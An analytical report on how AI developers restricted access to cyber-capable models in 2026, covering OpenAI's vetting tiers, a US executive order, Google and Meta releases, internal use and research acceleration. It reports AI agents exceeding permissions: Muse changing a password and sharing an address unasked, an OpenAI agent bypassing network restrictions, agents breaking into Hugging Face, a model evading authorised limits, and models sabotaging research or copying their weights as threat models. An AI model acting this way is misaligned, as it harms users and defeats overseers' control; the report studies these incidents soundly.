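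In April, the month Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued against limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". OpenAI expects the same abilities to become available worldwide almost regardless of what one company does, and notes that criminals already get useful help from mid-range models. In its view, restricting access therefore only gives defenders time to prepare, which hospitals, water utilities and small towns can't use if they never get the tools. OpenAI requires stricter vetting, security and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models.

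The argument depends on defenders fixing flaws faster than attackers who get past the identity checks can exploit them. Anthropic's experience with Glasswing gives reason to doubt this, because its partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in broad access, since individual applicants need a paid plan.

### What the tiers unlock

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. By May, it offered three levels of access to the next model, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”*: GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards, GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised break-ins. OpenAI launched the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on June 22, still only for trusted defenders.

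The current tiers date from August 10. Daybreak Blue covers most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red is for people who need to write exploits or attack a system with its owner's permission.

When a user sent a hacking request to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, a classifier outside the model might block it, or the model itself might refuse because of its training. Blue removed the classifier's blocks but kept the model's refusals. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login.

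| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI describes this as a measure of how often a model responds, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the answers worked. But they suggest that an impostor who got into Blue would gain almost nothing on requests like these.

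But Blue allows more than a reader might infer from the 2% figure. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Blue access did best under the standard step limit, ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber. Sol evidently writes exploits in some settings, so its refusals must depend partly on how someone presents the task. Blue users can also search for flaws more freely.

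### What OpenAI checks

Individuals must show a government identity document. The company Persona handles the verification, which also includes "know your customer" checks like a bank's and signals such as the condition of the person's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations go through a separate process, in which OpenAI may ask about their security work and how they plan to use the models.

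In August OpenAI added a requirement to use hardware security keys, small physical devices needed to sign in. The secret stays on the device, so a criminal can't steal it with a fake login page. An August copy of OpenAI's help page lists a deadline of September 1, 2026, for existing individual users. The current page lists October 1, so OpenAI apparently gave them an extra month. The rule doesn't apply to organisations, which have their own security requirements.

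In the newer products, approved users get relaxed safeguards only when they switch Daybreak on, and companies can limit it to particular staff and projects. This leaves fewer places from which someone could steal the extra access.

### Who gets in wrongly, and who stays out

A hardware key makes an account much harder to steal, but the owner can still easily lend the account by handing over the key or by signing in and letting someone else type. OpenAI forbids resale and sharing, but it has to detect them from the way people use the account.

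OpenAI deliberately allows some sharing. In June it started a partner programme that lets security companies build its models into their own products, and in August it announced an expansion in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the new partners. This is a sensible way to help a small hospital that could never run such a model itself. But OpenAI then depends on each partner to know who its own customers are, much as Anthropic depended on the contractor through which outsiders reached Mythos Preview.

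An identity check also can't reveal what an applicant intends to do. A security engineer with a real passport and job can still be planning a crime. The check probably deters some of these people, because the police could trace them, but it won't deter someone who expects to go undetected or lives beyond the reach of the police.

Honest defenders can also fail to get access. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and Red is closed to individual applicants, with a few exceptions. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an independent researcher whom OpenAI turns down may never learn why.

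Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. If the check stops 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones, it keeps out 80 attackers and 495 defenders. This may be worthwhile if each attacker could do great damage, but much less so if the 80 attackers can get similar help from another model while the defenders follow the rules and go without that help.

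Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. In November, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a TechCrunch report, some researchers thought the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

### Few figures on misuse

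OpenAI is well placed to measure how well its checks work. Its April plan describes monitoring after the event, comparing suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers, and downgrading or removing access. Because OpenAI has verified users' identities, it could also count how many banned users tried to return, which is nearly impossible with anonymous accounts.

Neither the August announcement nor the programme's overview page gives such a count or reports how many applicants OpenAI rejected, how many users it banned or how many approved users misused the models. The refusal figures come from tests, so they don't show how often real defenders get blocked. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that when OpenAI launched its latest security model in November, it said it was seeing "more attempts" to use its models for harm.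 The article doesn't give a number or specify whether any attempts came from approved accounts.

OpenAI has disclosed one failure of the checks. On its troubleshooting page, the company says it corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologises there for the disruption but doesn't say on the page how many accounts were affected or whether the error had let in people who should have failed verification.

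### The government's list of customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, 2026, two weeks after the order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, OpenAI announced that only a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the Trump administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol for now. The group had about 20 members, and the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had not named any of them.

OpenAI said Sol did not cross OpenAI's risk threshold. It must have meant the Critical threshold, because it rated Sol High. Its framework allowed it to release a High model with sufficient safeguards, so the test result alone didn't require the company to let officials approve each customer. OpenAI said it was restricting the release at the administration's request and that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

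However, OpenAI itself thought Sol might pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing it gradually. OpenAI reports that Sol completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts. The stronger version of Mythos Preview did about as well, so officials who were already worried about Mythos had reason to worry about Sol too.

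Sources disagree about whether the government was in charge. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, wrote that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports that a White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases, and said all cooperation was voluntary. OpenAI may have been legally free to refuse, but the government had just used export controls to remove a competitor's products from the market, and any company in OpenAI's position would have taken that into account.

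### The executive order and the trusted partners

The legal background is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in several steps:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
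2. A developer can ask whether its new model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

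Taking part is voluntary, and the order says it doesn't authorise a compulsory licence for AI models. The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public may therefore have to wait longer.

The agencies had 60 days, until the start of August, to design this process. Officials therefore approved Sol's first customers before it existed. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that the framework was complete.

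The government kept the new rules secret, but Axios learned some of them from three people, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026). One reported rule limits how the developer's own employees can use a new model during the 30-day review. If that is accurate, the review covers internal use, which most access restrictions do not.

The review does not cover open models, an exemption that *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on August 5. The exemption spares small developers a burden, but it means the government does not check the models that nobody can recall, only those whose developers can still withdraw access.

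Companies outside the process have trouble finding out how to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said trusted-partner status may be among the most sought-after in corporate America. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework. By then, large AI companies had read the rules, but most open-source developers had not.

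Secrecy is easier to justify for the government's hacking tests than for the qualifications it requires of trusted partners. If the government published the tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn something too. Publishing the general qualifications doesn't seem to carry a similar danger. While they are secret, a hospital network can't apply sensibly, and outsiders can't tell whether officials chose a company for its security work or for its political connections.

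The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It also objects that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the tests, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for partners. An extra assessor would take time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings and staff with relevant experience.

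### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In early August OpenAI said it was slowing work on its next model, Astra. The company couldn't rule out that Astra could write working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. In September it released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

The public can use Astra for writing secure code, reviewing it and fixing flaws. OpenAI reserves help with authorised break-ins and exploit writing for Red customers. Its help page lists who gets fewer refusals on each model, as of November:

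| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

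Blue members therefore get no extra help from Astra and must use a different model to get fewer refusals. Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište* reported in November that OpenAI was extending Blue access on Astra to more organisations and researchers. The help page still says OpenAI is working on this.

In OpenAI's test on RemoteExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks, Astra with Blue access refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Blue members get Astra with the standard safeguards, so the public version would probably have refused every task too. The result applies to requests that openly ask for exploits, and disguised requests might succeed more often.

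On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. Like Astra, it is rated Critical by OpenAI. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, so Red customers approved to use it get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals.

OpenAI's researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol had written exploits for 166 flaws with the same testing system. TechCrunch put the cost of the project at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. Outsiders have verified little of this, but if it is roughly right, a single dishonest customer could do a lot of damage on a modest budget.

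By default, OpenAI accepts requests from customers' software only if they come from approved networks, which should make a stolen access key useless to most thieves. Customers who don't let OpenAI retain their data must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using the model. OpenAI also monitors whether the model's actions match what the customer has permission to do, and limits requests that could cause severe harm to essential services. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, adds that OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious about what a user intends. The model can therefore still refuse requests from approved customers.

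At launch, only selected Red customers could use GPT-6 Cyber, including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI plans to offer it to all approved Red customers within weeks. If OpenAI also extends Astra's reduced refusals to Blue users, an individual with an identity document, a paid plan and a hardware key could apply to use a Critical model with some of its safeguards relaxed.

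## What Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers did

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models after alarming results in cybersecurity tests, but two companies are too few to show what developers usually do after such results. If the results cause the restrictions, we would expect other developers with similar results to have restricted their models too, and developers that tested carefully and found little danger not to have done so.

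A developer that releases a model without restrictions may have tested it for dangerous abilities and found none, or may have published no test at all. Customers can't tell which from the product itself, and only a published test gives them any evidence that the model is safe.

### Google held back two models for 13 days each

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model for programming, office work and cyber defence. At first, only cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind programme and some early testers could use it. Google limited access because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

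Google heavily hedged the test results behind this decision. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical levels for several dangerous abilities. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Google's conclusion that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" two of these levels, one for significant help with high-impact cyberattacks and one for biological information that could lead to severe harm. Google didn't say that Argon had reached either level, or even that it was definitely close.

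Google reported a more reassuring result on automated AI research and published its reasons for thinking the danger was limited. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of this work, although some parts of it were becoming automated.

The November 2025 edition of *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a survey of developers' published tests by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes how Google tested one of its earlier models for hacking ability. Some of the tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. Eight others covered scouting a target, building tools, using them and avoiding detection. The model crossed an early-warning threshold but not the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026, also crossed only the early-warning threshold,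 according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, and Google released it to the public anyway.

Google released a model to everyone after an early warning, but began with a restricted release when it could no longer rule out something more serious. Comparing these two decisions gives better evidence that test results matter than comparing different companies would, because the same developer made both under broadly similar rules. But the evidence comes from only one company, and the political situation had changed between the two releases.

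The terms of Fairwind resemble those of Anthropic's Glasswing. Google vets organisations, limits access to approved teams, and forbids them to resell or share that access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes Google's plan to give trusted defenders and its own teams a version "without cyber guardrails". Running costs probably don't explain the restriction, because Argon's introductory price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens was less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview.

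The restriction was brief. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on October 13, as Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026) reported. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes three safeguards against jailbreaks in the public version:

- The system analyses each request in the context of the conversation.
- Components inside the model look for dangerous requests disguised as harmless ones.
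- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and can stop the conversation partway through.

In Google's own tests, this version refused to write exploits or help make biological weapons. Google also admitted more organisations to Fairwind.

Two weeks later, Google did much the same with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. On October 28 it gave the model to some of the Fairwind defenders while it continued to test the safeguards, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). Google claimed state-of-the-art results for Carbon in finding, exploiting and fixing flaws. On November 10 it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Consumers needed a subscription costing $100 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely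 available around the world*.

Both restricted periods lasted 13 days, although Carbon was the more capable model. With only two releases this could be a coincidence, but it looks more like a standard launch schedule than a delay based on how dangerous each model was. Thirteen days is far less than the 90 days usually allowed for fixing a flaw. According to Engadget, Google says Carbon's first users quickly found previously unknown flaws, but many of these could still have been unfixed when Google released the model to the public.

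The 13 days make more sense as time to test the filters, one of the purposes Google gave. Google's report on Argon has sections on jailbreaks and independent testing, but Mowshowitz complained that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also noticed that Google sometimes switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always won. Argon was much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

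### Meta delayed Muse over a different kind of problem

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on September 15 that the company had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. He didn't cite a dangerous-capability test or a threshold as the reason. Muse is a personal agent that operates apps and software for its user, although ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), which reproduces his post, and some other reports call it an AI model.

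The only known test result concerns the agent's behaviour. In a recent test, Muse changed a user's password without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. An agent that does this can harm its own user even if it is useless to a hacker. The delay therefore doesn't show how Meta would respond to an alarming result on cyberattacks or biology, or what Meta's main models, called Muse Spark, can do.

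Meta's release of Muse suggests how a voluntary delay can end. Three anonymous sources who knew about an August meeting told the newspaper that Zuckerberg declared Muse ready despite the risks because he feared losing ground to Instinct, a 14-person startup. Meta disputes that Instinct was the reason, but its statement, as quoted, doesn't deny that there were known risks at launch. Meta released Muse on September 8, and the agent later gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

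Zuckerberg argued in his post that developers already have strong reasons to be careful, because people don't want agents that disobey them and companies are liable for harm. This is fairly convincing for a changed password, because the victim is a customer who can complain and leave. It is much less convincing for hacking. A criminal who gets a working exploit has no reason to complain, and the victim is someone else, who usually can't find out which model the attacker used and so can't hold its developer liable.

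### xAI and the Chinese developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does publish dangerous-capability tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. Despite its number, Grok 4.20 came before Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7. Its results can't establish that those models are safe, since each of them may have abilities that Grok 4.20 lacked.

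According to Hindustan Times, Grok 4.7 scored 68% on CWE-bench, a test of fixing security flaws, level with Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Google and OpenAI restricted access to those two models at first because of their hacking ability. Grok 4.7 may not have needed the same restriction, because a model can be good at repairing software without being good at attacking it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 58%, even though it has the abilities of a Mythos model behind its filters. CWE-bench is evidently a poor guide to which models are dangerous, so xAI would need to test Grok 4.7's hacking ability directly.

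The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish open-weight models, so they can't vet users as Google does in Fairwind. To restrict access to a dangerous model, they would have to test it before publishing it and keep the weights private if the result was alarming.

The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's survey listed more than ten published biology or chemistry tests for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them. R1 also predates 2026, so its record doesn't show what any of the three companies tested that year. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, has since helped write the risk-management framework mentioned earlier, but a framework can't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

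### The releases compared

| Developer | Model or product | Published result | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Could not rule out approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biology | Mainly vetted defenders for 13 days, then public with filters | Hacking ability; time to improve safeguards |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Company claims of leading results in exploiting flaws | Some vetted defenders for 13 days, then public | Time to test safeguards |
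| Meta | Muse, a personal agent | No capability result cited for the delay | Delayed several months | Safety and security |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | Tests on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation | None known | – |
| DeepSeek | R1 (2025) | None for biology or chemistry | None; open weights | – |

Argon is the only clear case here of a worrying capability result followed by a restriction. It fits the idea that test results cause restrictions, but the other releases are not evidence either way. A counterexample would be a developer that published an equally worrying result and then released its model to everyone without new safeguards.

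### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

Developers write their own thresholds, so the same ability can cross a threshold at one company and not at another. Mythos Preview's hacking ability crossed none at Anthropic, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. A table of crossed thresholds would therefore make Mythos Preview look less dangerous than Argon, even though Anthropic limited access more strictly.

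Cautious companies may also test more, which can make it look as if test results caused a restriction when caution led to both the testing and the restriction. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. One has careful managers, who pay for ten tests and would have limited the release whatever the tests found. The other runs no tests and sells its model to everyone. An outsider would see alarming results followed by a restriction at the first company and neither at the second. The difference between Anthropic and DeepSeek in 2025 could partly reflect this.

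Government pressure is the biggest problem with the Google comparison. Between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, persuaded OpenAI to limit a third and set up a voluntary review of new ones. Google announced Argon in the same week that it signed a voluntary White House accord on stronger internal controls. It said it was taking part in the government's review while it gradually widened access, and The Indian Express suggests that it wanted to avoid a conflict like Anthropic's. Without this pressure, Google might have released Argon to everyone at once, or it might have restricted the model anyway.

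This problem affects Anthropic and OpenAI less, at least in their early decisions. OpenAI began checking the identity of cybersecurity users in February and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, both before the export order and the government's review existed. Those decisions are therefore better evidence of what companies do on their own than any release after June.

### What the US testing agreements leave open

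In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models, made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops standards and does not regulate companies. It can warn a developer that a model is dangerous but cannot block its release, so the company decides what to do after a bad result.

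The agreements could still make developers much easier to compare. If the Center ran the same tests on Argon and Grok 4.7, with the same tools and number of attempts, differences in the companies' own testing would not affect the comparison. Outsiders could see whether companies with similar results made similar decisions, but only if the Center or the companies published the results.

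## Restricted models in use inside the companies

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it internally. Its staff test the model, write code with it and use it to help develop the next one. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced that it would not release the model to the public.

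Restricting a model's release moves risk from the public into the company only if the company then uses the model more, or with less care, than it would have after a normal release. If internal use carries on as before, the risk from that use stays the same. Any risk moved into the company counts against the benefit of the restriction, but risk that was already there only means that the restriction covers less than people may assume.

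### Why a model can be dangerous before release

In early 2025, many developers' safety policies focused on testing models shortly before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) compared this approach to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because those products mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it. Someone could steal its files, or an employee could misuse it. Even during training, the model itself could take actions that nobody intended, such as sabotaging research or copying its files to an outside computer.

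A company can end the last two dangers by shutting the model down, but thieves can steal its files for as long as the company keeps them. Withholding a model doesn't remove this risk, though it probably doesn't increase it much. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) think an internal model is no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. They add that it becomes a more attractive target as its lead over public models grows.

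*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) focuses on another danger, AI research that speeds up where outsiders can't see it. A company could use its best model to do part of its researchers' work, get a better model sooner, and then use that one to go faster still. If the model secretly pursued its own aims, it could influence the models that came after it. Even if it did what its owners wanted, they could gain a great deal of power before any government noticed.

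Stix and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders knew very little at the time about how companies used their models internally, so they had to argue mainly from incentives. One incentive could cause true displacement. If a model speeds up research, selling it also helps competitors, so its developer may prefer to keep it for internal use. Filters can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. For example, Fable 5's filter on building frontier AI models presumably doesn't apply to Anthropic's own researchers, whose job is to build them.

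### Anthropic's use of its Mythos models

The dates suggest that withholding Mythos Preview did little to reduce Anthropic's internal use of it. Anthropic had started using the model well before the announcement, and would have done so whether or not it planned to sell it. Long periods of internal use are not new. Delaney and colleagues point out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023.

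The restriction could still have increased internal use. Selling a model takes computing capacity, and if Anthropic didn't need that capacity for the public, its own researchers may have got more of it. An evaluator could check this by comparing how much Anthropic spent on running the model internally before and after April 7. A rise alone would prove little, because the company's use of AI was already growing each month. As a hypothetical example, if internal spending rose by 50% over two months and the earlier trend predicted 45%, the restriction could account for only the remaining 5 percentage points.

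Anthropic has records that could help answer this. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining the company's research, and that METR's data included Anthropic's spending on running AI agents over time.

Staff may also use versions with fewer safeguards than the Glasswing partners had. Anthropic kept copies of Mythos Preview that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests and used one in a virology trial, as Delaney and colleagues note. Testers need such copies to learn what a model can do, so some of this risk comes from the capability tests.

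The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models remained after the company resumed public releases in June. METR learned of three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Staff using the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. None of the three is known to have been held back because of a dangerous-capability test. Anthropic appears to routinely work with unreleased models that are better than its public ones, which is another reason to doubt that the April restriction created the gap.

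Government orders can apply to a company's internal use of its models, which the company's own restrictions often don't cover. The June export order did this, and the classified review of new models reportedly does too.

### OpenAI's pauses

Several of OpenAI's restrictions in 2026 applied to its own work. In July the company disclosed that it had paused an internal model and later restored it. A pause lowers the risk of internal use while it lasts, but the benefit after the model returns depends on what the company fixed in the meantime.

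On August 7, when OpenAI couldn't yet rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Projects that met the controls could continue.

Eleven days later, OpenAI announced another pause, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. For two weeks, it had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. This training rewards a model when it succeeds at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

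These pauses reduced some internal use of Astra, which is the opposite of displacement. But pausing a model's release preparations can also delay the release, and until then only insiders have the model. If they continue other work on it, they get a longer head start over the public. OpenAI may also have moved the idle computers and staff to other models. Without records of how it used them during those two weeks, outsiders can't tell how much the pause reduced OpenAI's overall internal use of AI.

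OpenAI ordered a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The pause covered much of what makes internal use dangerous, because a model without tools can do little except produce text.

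### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version from before the final stages of training, to train it further.

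OpenAI shelved the model because of its behaviour, not a dangerous ability, which makes internal use more worrying. Keeping a model away from strangers removes most of the danger if the concern is that it would help them write malware. But an agent that exceeds its permissions could do more damage inside OpenAI, where it might have access to training systems and security controls, than on a customer's laptop.

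OpenAI already had the base model, so keeping it doesn't show that the danger moved inside the company. Since models often acquire this kind of fault late in training, further training could also correct it. The danger would have moved if the cancelled release had led OpenAI to use GPT-6.1 Astra for more internal work than planned, but no report suggests this. The restriction may also have been mainly a delay. By November, OpenAI's help pages listed a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI built it from the same base model, the public got much of the shelved model's ability within weeks, in a version OpenAI considered better behaved.

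### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The best evidence on hidden research is Anthropic's estimate, made in September, that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that people still supervised this work. The estimate also depends partly on Claude models' ratings of how much Claude had contributed.

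A model's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects but people could have done them just as quickly, research hasn't accelerated. A model can also save its users a lot of time without leading any projects.

Another estimate is based on the amount of code written. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Claude had checked the mathematics, but no person besides Kwa had.

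METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured progress in the models instead. Anthropic keeps an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case part of its acceleration was not new to the industry. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's own caution that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

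The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection, which Rodriguez considers the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such a run tends to produce a one-off jump. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If 5 of those 19 points came from the jump, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord got the same ratio from the actual scores.

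METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ord, because computing power can grow at a steady average rate and still increase in large steps. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's main reasons for its conclusion were in the material Anthropic had removed, which left only the benchmark scores.

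| Estimate of the new pace | Times the old pace | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Anthropic's index, including unreleased models |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3–3) | All its evidence, including what Anthropic removed |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | The index, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR's comparison with other companies | 1.4 | Benchmarks that include rivals' models |
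| Toby Ord | 1.4 | The index, allowing for a one-off jump |

All these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than before, though it is much less certain that the pace has doubled. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear right answers, and progress on other work may be slower.

METR's figure was 1.9 rather than 1.7 because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Outsiders who follow only public releases can therefore miss some of the acceleration while it is happening.

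METR tentatively estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old pace, instead of 1.9 times. People still direct the research. METR heard that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study.

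Access restrictions probably did not start the acceleration, because Anthropic's pace changed around October 2025, six months before it withheld Mythos Preview. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part at first and that AI contributed more later, so a restriction could have added to the acceleration in 2026. But Anthropic would have had strong reasons to use its best models for research even if it had sold every one of them immediately.

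### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say when they depended on missing evidence, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

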